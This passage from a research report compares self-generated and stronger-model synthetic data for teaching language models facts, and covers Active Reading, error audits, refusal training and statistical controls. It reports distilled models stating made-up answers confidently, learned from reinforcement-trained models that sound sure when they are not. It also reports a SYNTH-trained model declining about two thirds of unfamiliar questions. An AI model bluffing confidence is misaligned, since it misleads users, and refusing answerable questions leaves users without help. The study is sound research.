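A model trained only on fresh text scored 55%. In the middle column, a fact survives only if fresh text or the previous model's text contains it. In the last column, the weights carry facts over between rounds, so the model keeps adding to what it knows. Fine-tuning an existing model on its own answers is closer to the last column, and one round should do much less damage than ten.

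Keeping the same weights can be worse than restarting, though. When Le repeated the experiment with abstracts of real research papers, the model that kept its weights got worse at predicting rare words than the one that restarted. When 40% of the invented people moved between rounds and 30% of the text was fresh, the model that kept its weights also gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the model that restarted.

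Filtering a model's writing by confidence can speed up the loss of rare words. In a test on Wikipedia text, Le kept either the half to which the model assigned the highest probability or a random half. After ten rounds, 5% of the rare words remained with confidence filtering and 57% with random selection. Selecting text with an internal probe, as in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, might also favour familiar material, although a probe predicts truth rather than likelihood.

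Developers can keep rare subjects in the generated data by naming them in the prompts. But a model that knows little about an obscure person has to decline or make something up, so covering more subjects can mean more false statements unless the model is given a source. A stronger model has the same problem with subjects it doesn't know.

### Active Reading

Giving either generator a document that contains the facts removes this limit, because the generator no longer has to recall them. In the example with 1,000 facts, both models could in principle state all of them. The training text then has to include every fact in forms the trained model can learn from.

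In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the generator chooses those forms. Given a document, it proposes ways to study it, such as putting the events of a historical period on a timeline or linking a new fact about a person to facts it has already learned. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, writing a new text each time. In a second version, aimed at a particular test, the generator first writes questions covering everything in the document, then a study strategy for each question.

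They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each rewriting method and tested it without giving it any documents to consult. SimpleWikiQA is a set of 3,449 difficult SimpleQA questions answerable from Wikipedia. FinanceBench contains questions about companies' financial filings. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
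| Untuned | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Untuned, with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the untuned model did with the document. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.6% with the document, so the smaller, trained model was still far from the best possible result. On FinanceBench, Active Reading worked well for questions that only required finding a figure, but having the document was much more useful when questions also required reasoning.

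Coverage of facts doesn't explain these differences. Lin and colleagues took 100 of the test questions and had a large Llama model judge whether each method's text contained the answers. The question-and-answer text had the highest coverage, but the model learned less from it than from Active Reading. After 75 pieces of text per document, every method had covered most of the answers. Active Reading stood out for its variety, as its texts about any one document shared fewer word sequences with each other than the paraphrases or the question-and-answer lists did. The coverage arithmetic above therefore gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, because a fact that appears in the data may still be hard to recall.

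They also compared generators of two sizes, which gives one of the few direct comparisons between self-training and distillation.

| Model in training | Text from the 8B model | Text from the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 66.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 70B | 71.5% | 77.1% |

Both models learned more from text written by a model of their own size. The 8-billion-parameter model's 4-point advantage from such text is about 3.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though a second training run might give a different one. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model learns best from text close to its own level of understanding. The 70-billion-parameter model's result doesn't help test that idea, since the larger model's text may simply be better than the smaller model's.

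When Lin and colleagues added Wikipedia articles until the document set was 16 times as large, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. When one partly trained model was asked who won a certain award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A higher learning rate and more ordinary training text restored the lost accuracy.

They then used the method on all 6 million articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA test correctly, compared with 7.3% for the original and 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. But it got worse at some other things. Its score on one programming test, for example, fell from 48.0% to 39.4%.

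### How many errors the text contains

Audits of generated training data have found anywhere from a few errors to many. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical models, a clinician read 60 generated items and found factual errors in six, hallucinations in four and ambiguous questions in ten. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports clear errors in 11 of 40 training answers (27.5%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 43%). Including less certain errors, such as an invented score cutoff, raises the total to 16 of 40. A single language model did that audit, so both counts are rough.

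Yang gives a more controlled comparison. A model learned to write new documents related to existing ones, with no check for accuracy. Factual errors appeared in 1.8% of the real documents, 15.1% of those generated by a model trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, and 8.7% of those generated by a model trained on 50 billion. About a third of the documents in each set contained nothing that could be judged true or false, and excluding them raises the rates to about 3%, 23% and 13%. The generator trained on more text made fewer errors, which supports the case for using a better-informed generator when there is no source.

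Automatic checking misses many errors. In *MeditronFO*, the clinician found factual errors in six items and hallucinations in four. Each of two language-model judges caught three of the six and one of the four. In the 1,000-fact example, a judge that caught half the errors would leave 35 false statements in the stronger model's text and 10 in the smaller model's. GPT-4o may have done better at cleaning the answers in the television experiment, because it compared each one with a short passage from the manual.

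### Which errors the trained model picks up

Consistent errors in a generator's texts should do more damage to a trained model than scattered ones. Suppose a generator writes ten training texts that give the date of a castle built in 1421. If the generator has learned the wrong year, 1412, all ten texts give that year and the trained model will probably learn it. If the generator has learned the right year but makes a slip in one text, the other nine outweigh the mistake. Consistent errors are also harder to find by comparing a generator's answers with one another.

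*The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) gives examples of errors that did not pass from a large model to a smaller one trained on its explanations of film recommendations. The large model linked *Back to the Future* with *The Wizard of Oz* for no good reason, while the smaller one gave a more cautious and accurate explanation. The smaller model often left out such inventions, perhaps because it has less room to memorise odd details. However, these are selected examples, and the study does not report how often errors disappeared.

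*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that small models answered correctly before distillation but wrongly afterwards. On factual questions, the distilled models often made up answers and stated them confidently. The paper attributes this to stronger models that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to sound sure when they were not. Nearly every training answer has this overconfident tone, so a small model can easily learn it without memorising any particular mistake. A lack of refusals would therefore be a more serious fault in a stronger model's text than a few wrong dates.

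Self-training avoids importing another model's errors but can strengthen the model's own. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models became more likely to repeat their own falsehoods after reinforcement learning rewarded the texts containing them.

### Tying every example to a passage

A source passage can deal with errors and missing refusals together. Meta's factuality procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, works like this:

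1. Take a passage from the model's original training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
4. Have Llama 3 compare the answers with the passage and also judge how informative they are.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training target.

The correct answers show what the model can recall, and the refusals are for questions that this particular model gets wrong. Meta's stated aim was for the model to "know what it knows", and the procedure isn't meant to add facts.

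*It's All Training* (2026) also uses passages to teach facts. Its training set, SYNTH, has about 80 billion tokens based on some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote examples to train smaller writing models, which then produced most of the text. For each question, the writing model was given the passage the question came from and a related one. About 80% of the questions called for an ordinary answer, and the rest called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these, the trained model would have seen only confident answers and learned always to give one.

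The main argument for this design is that it trains a model to state facts from a source instead of things that merely sound plausible. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph because its text can contain claims that are not in the source, and Active Reading because it has no step for verifying facts. The risk is real, but nobody has trained the same model on SYNTH and on Active Reading's text to compare how many false claims it makes. Putting a passage in the generating model's prompt makes invented claims less likely but doesn't guarantee that the finished answer is right.

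The study trained models from scratch on SYNTH and tested them with questions about 500 subjects from the dataset's articles. A checker labelled each claim in their answers as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The first precision figure in the table leaves out inconclusive claims, and the second counts them against the model, as FActScore does.

| Model | Supported / (supported + contradicted) | Supported / all claims |
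|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 600 million parameters | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion (1 billion active) | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The last two models use only about a billion of their parameters for each token. By the stricter measure, the SYNTH models did best despite training on far less text. But all the test subjects came from SYNTH's articles, which gave those models an advantage.

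A second test used 600 Wikipedia subjects outside those articles. The larger SYNTH model declined to answer on roughly 67% of them, up from 20% in the first test, and its precision on the rest was 62%, excluding inconclusive claims. OLMoE, which had trained on web text, declined on 7% and had a precision of 81%. Training on SYNTH had made the model more likely to decline on unfamiliar subjects, but OLMoE had learned more about them.

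Over all 600 prompts, counting only attempted answers, the SYNTH model averaged 1.6 supported and 1.0 contradicted claims, and OLMoE averaged 17.6 and 4.1. If we ignore inconclusive claims, the SYNTH model is the better choice only when a false claim costs more than about five times as much as a true one is worth:

λ = (10,581 − 960) / (2,459 − 596) ≈ 5.2

The numbers are the two models' total supported and contradicted claims. If every inconclusive claim were false, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8.

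*It's All Training* fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model on text generated from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles. The model's FActScore on the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%, so most of its claims about them still lacked support.

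## How to make the comparison fair

Two generators usually differ in more than their factual knowledge. The stronger one may also write longer answers, state more facts and refuse fewer questions, and each of these can change the trained model's accuracy. A fair test changes only the generator and keeps everything else equal.

Which differences to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing between two generators should let their answers differ in length and coverage, because those differences come with the choice of generator. A researcher who wants to know why one generator works better has to hold length and coverage equal. If a stronger model's main advantage is that it covers more facts, an experiment that gives both training sets the same facts will show no advantage, and a developer who relies on that result may pick the wrong generator.

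### Documents and search

If one generator writes from the correct page of a manual and the other from whatever page a search system returns, any advantage in the first one's data may be due to the search rather than to the generator. Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the manual sections themselves and giving the same ones to both generators.

Search can matter as much as the choice of model. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, tested a question-answering system for the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. On 19 of the questions, they replaced the component that ranks search results with an older one that often failed. The share of essential facts that the answers included fell from 64.5% to 31.8%, and the share of claims that the retrieved documents did not support rose from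 7.7% to 30.0%.

They also kept the search and the grading fixed and had ten different models answer 50 questions. The models stated between 58.1% and 70.3% of the essential facts, while their unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Gemma4, with 31 billion parameters, made the fewest unsupported claims but stated only 62.3% of the essential facts, while GPT-5.4 stated 70.3%. Nobody fine-tuned these models, so the result isn't direct evidence about training data. But it shows that a comparison that measures only how many facts a model states can miss most of the difference in hallucination.

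Document access should also match between training and testing. Lewis and colleagues criticise the FLAME experiment for using documents to prepare the training answers and then testing the model without them. The resulting low score could be mistaken for a fault in the generator. If the aim is to teach the model new facts, testing without documents is correct, but then both generators need the documents when they write the training answers, and neither trained model should have them in the test.

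Finally, a fair comparison separates results where the model received the correct passage from results where the search failed to find it. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about a technical manual. They measured the percentage of correct answers for PA-RAG, which trains on a stronger model's questions and answers, and for their own method, DKL, which trains mostly on the manual's text.

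| Method | Search found the passage | Search failed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-RAG | 92.7 | 74.1 | 84.7 |
| DKL | 92.1 | 79.3 | 86.6 |

The methods tie when the search succeeds, so nearly all of DKL's lead comes from failed searches. If s is the share of successful searches, a method's overall score is

s × (score when found) + (1 − s) × (score when not found).

The figures in the table imply that s was about 0.57. If a better search system raised s to 0.95, PA-RAG would score 91.8 and DKL 91.5. The overall score therefore depends on the search system as well as the training.

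### Five ways to match the amount of data

Experimenters often use the same number of examples from each model. They could instead match the number of tokens, facts or training steps, or the cost of generation, and each of these is a different control. In the invented case below, the trained model's own answers average 40 tokens and 2 facts, and a stronger model's average 80 tokens and 3 facts. The stronger model costs ten times as much per token, no fact repeats, and each training step uses ten examples. Each cell gives the figure for the trained model's own data first.

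| Held equal | Examples | Tokens | Facts | Steps per epoch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 40,000 / 80,000 | 2,000 / 3,000 | 100 / 100 | 40 / 800 |
| Tokens | 2,000 / 1,000 | 80,000 / 80,000 | 4,000 / 3,000 | 200 / 100 | 80 / 800 |
| Facts | 1,500 / 1,000 | 60,000 / 80,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 150 / 100 | 60 / 800 |
| Cost | 2,000 / 100 | 80,000 / 8,000 | 4,000 / 300 | 200 / 10 | 80 / 80 |

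The stronger model's data contain 50% more facts than the self-generated data when both datasets have the same number of examples, but less than a tenth as many when both cost the same. In either comparison, a researcher could conclude that one generator is better when the results only show that training on more facts is better.

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, found that which model's data works better can depend on whether the comparison matches the number of solutions or the compute used to generate them. They trained Gemma2-9B on solutions to mathematics problems, written either by Gemma2-9B itself or by the larger Gemma2-27B, and kept only solutions with the right final answer. The compute needed to generate a solution is roughly proportional to the model's size, so three solutions from the smaller model take about as much as one from the larger.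 The larger model's data worked better when each model wrote one solution per problem, but when the smaller model wrote three for each one from the larger, its own data gave accuracy 3.8% higher in relative terms, partly because its three attempts solved more of the problems.

The smaller model's advantage depended on having the right answers to check against. Without a check, more than 65% of the solutions from both models were wrong, and the larger model's data did slightly better even at equal compute. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro as the generators, however, data from Flash, the cheaper model, did better with or without a check. Extra attempts should also help less with facts than with mathematics, because a model can't recall a fact it has never stored, however many times it tries.

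The amount of generated text can change how methods rank, even when the generators are equally strong. *SPA* tests several ways of rewriting the SQuAD passages used in the SEAL experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point for both the writer and the trained model. With five texts per passage, as in SEAL, accuracy was 58.2%, and with 27 it was 70.7%. SEAL's reward-trained writer did best when there was little text. At 120 million tokens it levelled off at 74.2%, while plain rephrasing reached 86.9% and SPA's own method, which uses seven fixed prompts, reached 91.3%. SEAL's texts were very repetitive, compressing to about a nineteenth of their size, compared with a fifth for the rephrasings. Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL with GPT-4.1 at no more than five texts per passage, so their ranking may not hold for larger amounts.

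The ranking of two methods can also depend on how long they are trained. In Kaplan and colleagues' run on Alpaca data, after three epochs ordinary fine-tuning was 2.2 points ahead of training with a drift penalty, but after five it was 5.7 points behind. A single test could have favored either method. Testing at several stages of training and with several amounts of data would show whether a ranking is stable.

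### Prompts, checking, length and refusals

The instructions given to a generator can matter as much as its ability. *SPA* trained Llama 3 8B on 27 million tokens of text about a set of long articles, using two generators and two kinds of prompt. The table shows the trained model's accuracy when tested without access to the articles.

| Prompt | gpt-oss-120b writes | GPT-4o writes |
|---|---|---|
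| Questions and answers | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| SPA's seven prompts | 52.3% | 55.5% |

Changing the generator to GPT-4o adds 3 to 4 points and changing the prompt adds 4 to 5, so comparing gpt-oss-120b using the seven prompts with GPT-4o using the plain one would make gpt-oss-120b look like the better generator. Both generators should get the same prompts, and the experimenter should spend equal effort improving them for each. If the aim is to compare answers, both should also answer the same questions, which they did not do in the television experiment because each generator wrote its own questions.

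Correcting the generated answers before fine-tuning can also distort the comparison. If each model checks its own answers, the experiment measures the combined effect of generating and checking. If the stronger model checks both sets, as in the television experiment, its corrections may hide a difference between the original answers. Using the same checker for both sets is a good control, but the experiment also needs a version trained on the uncorrected answers and a count of how many answers the checker changed.

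Length affects some measures of hallucination more than others. A rater who marks a whole reply as a hallucination if it contains one unsupported claim will mark longer replies more often. If every claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that a reply with k claims contains an error is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a reply contains at least one error is 6.8% with seven claims and 8.6% with nine. Two models with the same error rate per claim could therefore produce almost the same gap as the 7 and 9 hallucinations per hundred replies in the television experiment. The difference in length in that experiment was smaller, with the distilled model's replies about 10% longer overall. Trimming the training answers to the same number of claims helps, but the trained models may still write replies of different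 lengths, so experimenters should report errors per claim as well as per reply.

The comparison also needs to control for the number of refusals in the training data, since a difference in refusals may explain part of the result that Wee and Baghdadi reported. The choice of questions to refuse matters too, so the simplest control is to add identical refusal examples to both sets.

### Writing and marking the test

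If the model that generates the training data also writes the test, it may gain an unfair advantage, as GPT-4o may have in the experiment by Abonizio and colleagues. People or an unrelated model should write the test instead.

A related problem is that a language model used to mark the answers may favour models trained on its own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge which copy gave better replies. They measured favouritism by comparing how often two judges picked the same copy. If GPT-4o picks the copy trained on its own answers in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that copy in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher. The final score is the average of this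 excess and Gemini's excess for the copy trained on Gemini's answers.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the trained model was Mistral 7B and 27.9% when it was Qwen2.5-14B. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the bias varies a lot between pairs. The bias was strongest on subjective questions. Checking a claim against a passage is less subjective, so the bias is probably smaller in factual tests.

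The television experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a relative of GPT-4o, to check the claims, so any bias towards related models should have raised the distilled model's score. Such bias can't explain why the self-trained model did as well as the distilled one on the regular test, but it might explain part of the distilled model's 0.7-point lead on the larger set of questions. Sainju and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Claude model to judge answers from GPT-5.4, then having a Gemini model mark the main system's answers again. The two judges agreed well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.8.

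### How many questions it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For two hallucination rates p₁ and p₂ and a separate set of questions for each model, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 7% and 9%,

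n = 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0819) / 0.02² ≈ 2,900 answers per model.

With only 100 answers per model, as in the television experiment's human ratings, the same test could reliably tell 7% only from about 20%.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number. Some questions are hard for both models, and these add noise when each model gets its own set. With shared questions they cancel out, because only questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, the term in square brackets falls by

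2ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ).

| Correlation between errors | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 1,450 |
| 0.75 | 740 |

If the two models' hallucinations had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, both models would hallucinate on about 62 of the 1,450 questions, only the better model on 39, and only the worse one on 69. The evidence for a difference is the gap between 39 and 69. Two copies of one model with similar training probably make many of the same mistakes, so pairing their answers by question should help a lot.

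These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. The test would need about nine times as many questions of the same kind to regain the lost precision. The television experiment's 534 questions cover only 208 sections, so its scores may be less certain than the earlier calculations suggest. It is better to ask one question about each of many passages. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that handles both pairing and grouped questions.

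A claim that two generators are equally good needs its own test, because a small study will usually find no significant difference even if one exists. Before running the study, the experimenter should choose the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between plus and minus that limit. If both models hallucinate 8% of the time, showing that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 3,150 answers per model, or about 1,600 questions if both models answer the same ones and their results have a correlation of 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits fixed in advance and a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For training data, a null test would have one generator write two sets independently. If models trained on those two sets differ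 by 2 points, a 2-point gap between generators is weak evidence that one is better.

### Repeating the training

More test questions can't remove the chance differences between training runs. If τ is the standard deviation of a model's score over repeated runs, R is the number of runs per training set and V is the variance from the questions, then roughly

(standard error of the difference)² = V/n + 2τ²/R.

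If τ is 1 percentage point, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 points. With one run per set, the second term alone gives 1.41, so no number of questions would be enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need about 6,800 shared questions with five runs per set, or about 2,400 with ten.

Each repeat of the experiment has to include the training itself. Sainju and colleagues scored their system with three random seeds but reused the stored answers each time, so the scores hardly varied. They warn that this is not evidence that the system is stable.

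### What the existing studies controlled

The table lists the main controls in six studies. Four of the studies compare a model's own text with a stronger model's. *Factuality Finetuning* compares a model's own text with Wikipedia's, and Yang's test replaced GPT-4-Turbo with a weak generator similar to the trained model.

| Study | Documents | Amount of data | Checking | Refusals | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
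| Lewis and colleagues | Same sections, in training and test | Equal examples | GPT-4o for both | Not matched | Human questions; people and a relative of GPT-4o marked the answers |
| Wee and Baghdadi | None at any stage | Equal examples | TriviaQA's answers for both | Not matched | Independent of both models |
| Zweiger and colleagues | Same passages, absent in the test | Equal texts per passage | None | Not relevant | Human questions, but SEAL's rewards used similar ones |
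| Abonizio and colleagues | Same articles, absent in the test | Equal versions per article | None | Not relevant | GPT-4o wrote the questions |
| Yang | Same articles, absent in the test | Compared over a range of sizes | None | Not relevant | Independent of both generators |
| *Factuality Finetuning* | Used only for reference text and checking | Equal claims | Varied separately | Matched | One model both filtered the data and marked the answers |

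Each study lacks at least one control, but it is often clear which way the results are likely to be biased. The questions in Abonizio and colleagues' test should favour GPT-4o, so Llama-2's tie with it on paraphrases is more convincing. SEAL's small lead over GPT-4.1 is less convincing because SEAL was trained with SQuAD questions, which should give it an advantage.

Unlike the other experiments, the Active Reading experiment trained models of two sizes on text from generators of both sizes. Each model learned more from the generator of its own size, by 4.0 points for the smaller model and 5.6 points for the larger. If one generator's text were better overall, that could explain either result alone, but not both. On average, text from a generator of the same size had an advantage of 4.8 points, while the larger generator's text had an overall advantage of only 0.8 points.

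### A full design

A complete experiment would vary the generator, the checker and access to documents independently. Each cell below stands for two training sets, one written by the model to be trained and one by a stronger model, and gives the question that comparing them would answer.

| Document access | No cleaning | The smaller model cleans both | The stronger model cleans both |
|---|---|---|---|
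| None at any stage | Whose memory gives better training answers? | Can the smaller model catch either generator's errors? | Does it matter who writes if a better-informed model checks? |
| For writing and cleaning only | Who is better at teaching new facts? | Can a company teach its model new facts without outside help? | Does strong checking make up for a weaker writer? |
| In writing, cleaning, training and testing | Who gives better practice in using a document? | Can a company train a grounded assistant without outside help? | Does the television result hold up in a larger test? |

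The experiment would run as follows:

1. For the two rows with documents, choose texts published after both models' training ended, so that neither generator can add the facts from memory. For the first row, use older facts and record which of them the smaller model already knows.
2. Have people or an unrelated model write the training and test questions.
3. Have both generators answer the same training questions with the same prompts. Make one version with equal facts and refusals, and another that leaves the answers as written.
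4. Train ten models on each set, with the same number of steps, and test them at several points.
5. Give all the models the same test questions, ideally one per passage. Report right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and in the last row report results with correct and retrieved passages separately.
6. Have people check a sample of the automatic marks.

The 18 sets in the table would need 180 training runs, or 360 with both versions of each set. This is practical for a small model with a few hundred examples per set. To separate the effects of wording and facts, each cell could include another set in which the smaller model restates the stronger model's answers, much as *MIXSD* has a model put supplied answers in its own words. If the restated answers work better than the originals, the unfamiliar wording was harmful.

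The experimenter can measure how much cleaning reduces the difference between generators by subtracting the gap with cleaning from the gap without it. Suppose that without cleaning, the self-trained model hallucinates in 12% of replies and the distilled model in 9%, and that with cleaning, both hallucinate in 8%. Cleaning has then removed a 3-point gap. This calculation combines the uncertainty of four models instead of two, so detecting an effect of a given size requires about twice as many questions and training runs.

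A team that can run only part of the design could start with the first two cells of the bottom row. These cells repeat the television experiment without GPT-4o as the cleaner, and would show whether a company that can't send its documents to anyone else can rely on its own small model.
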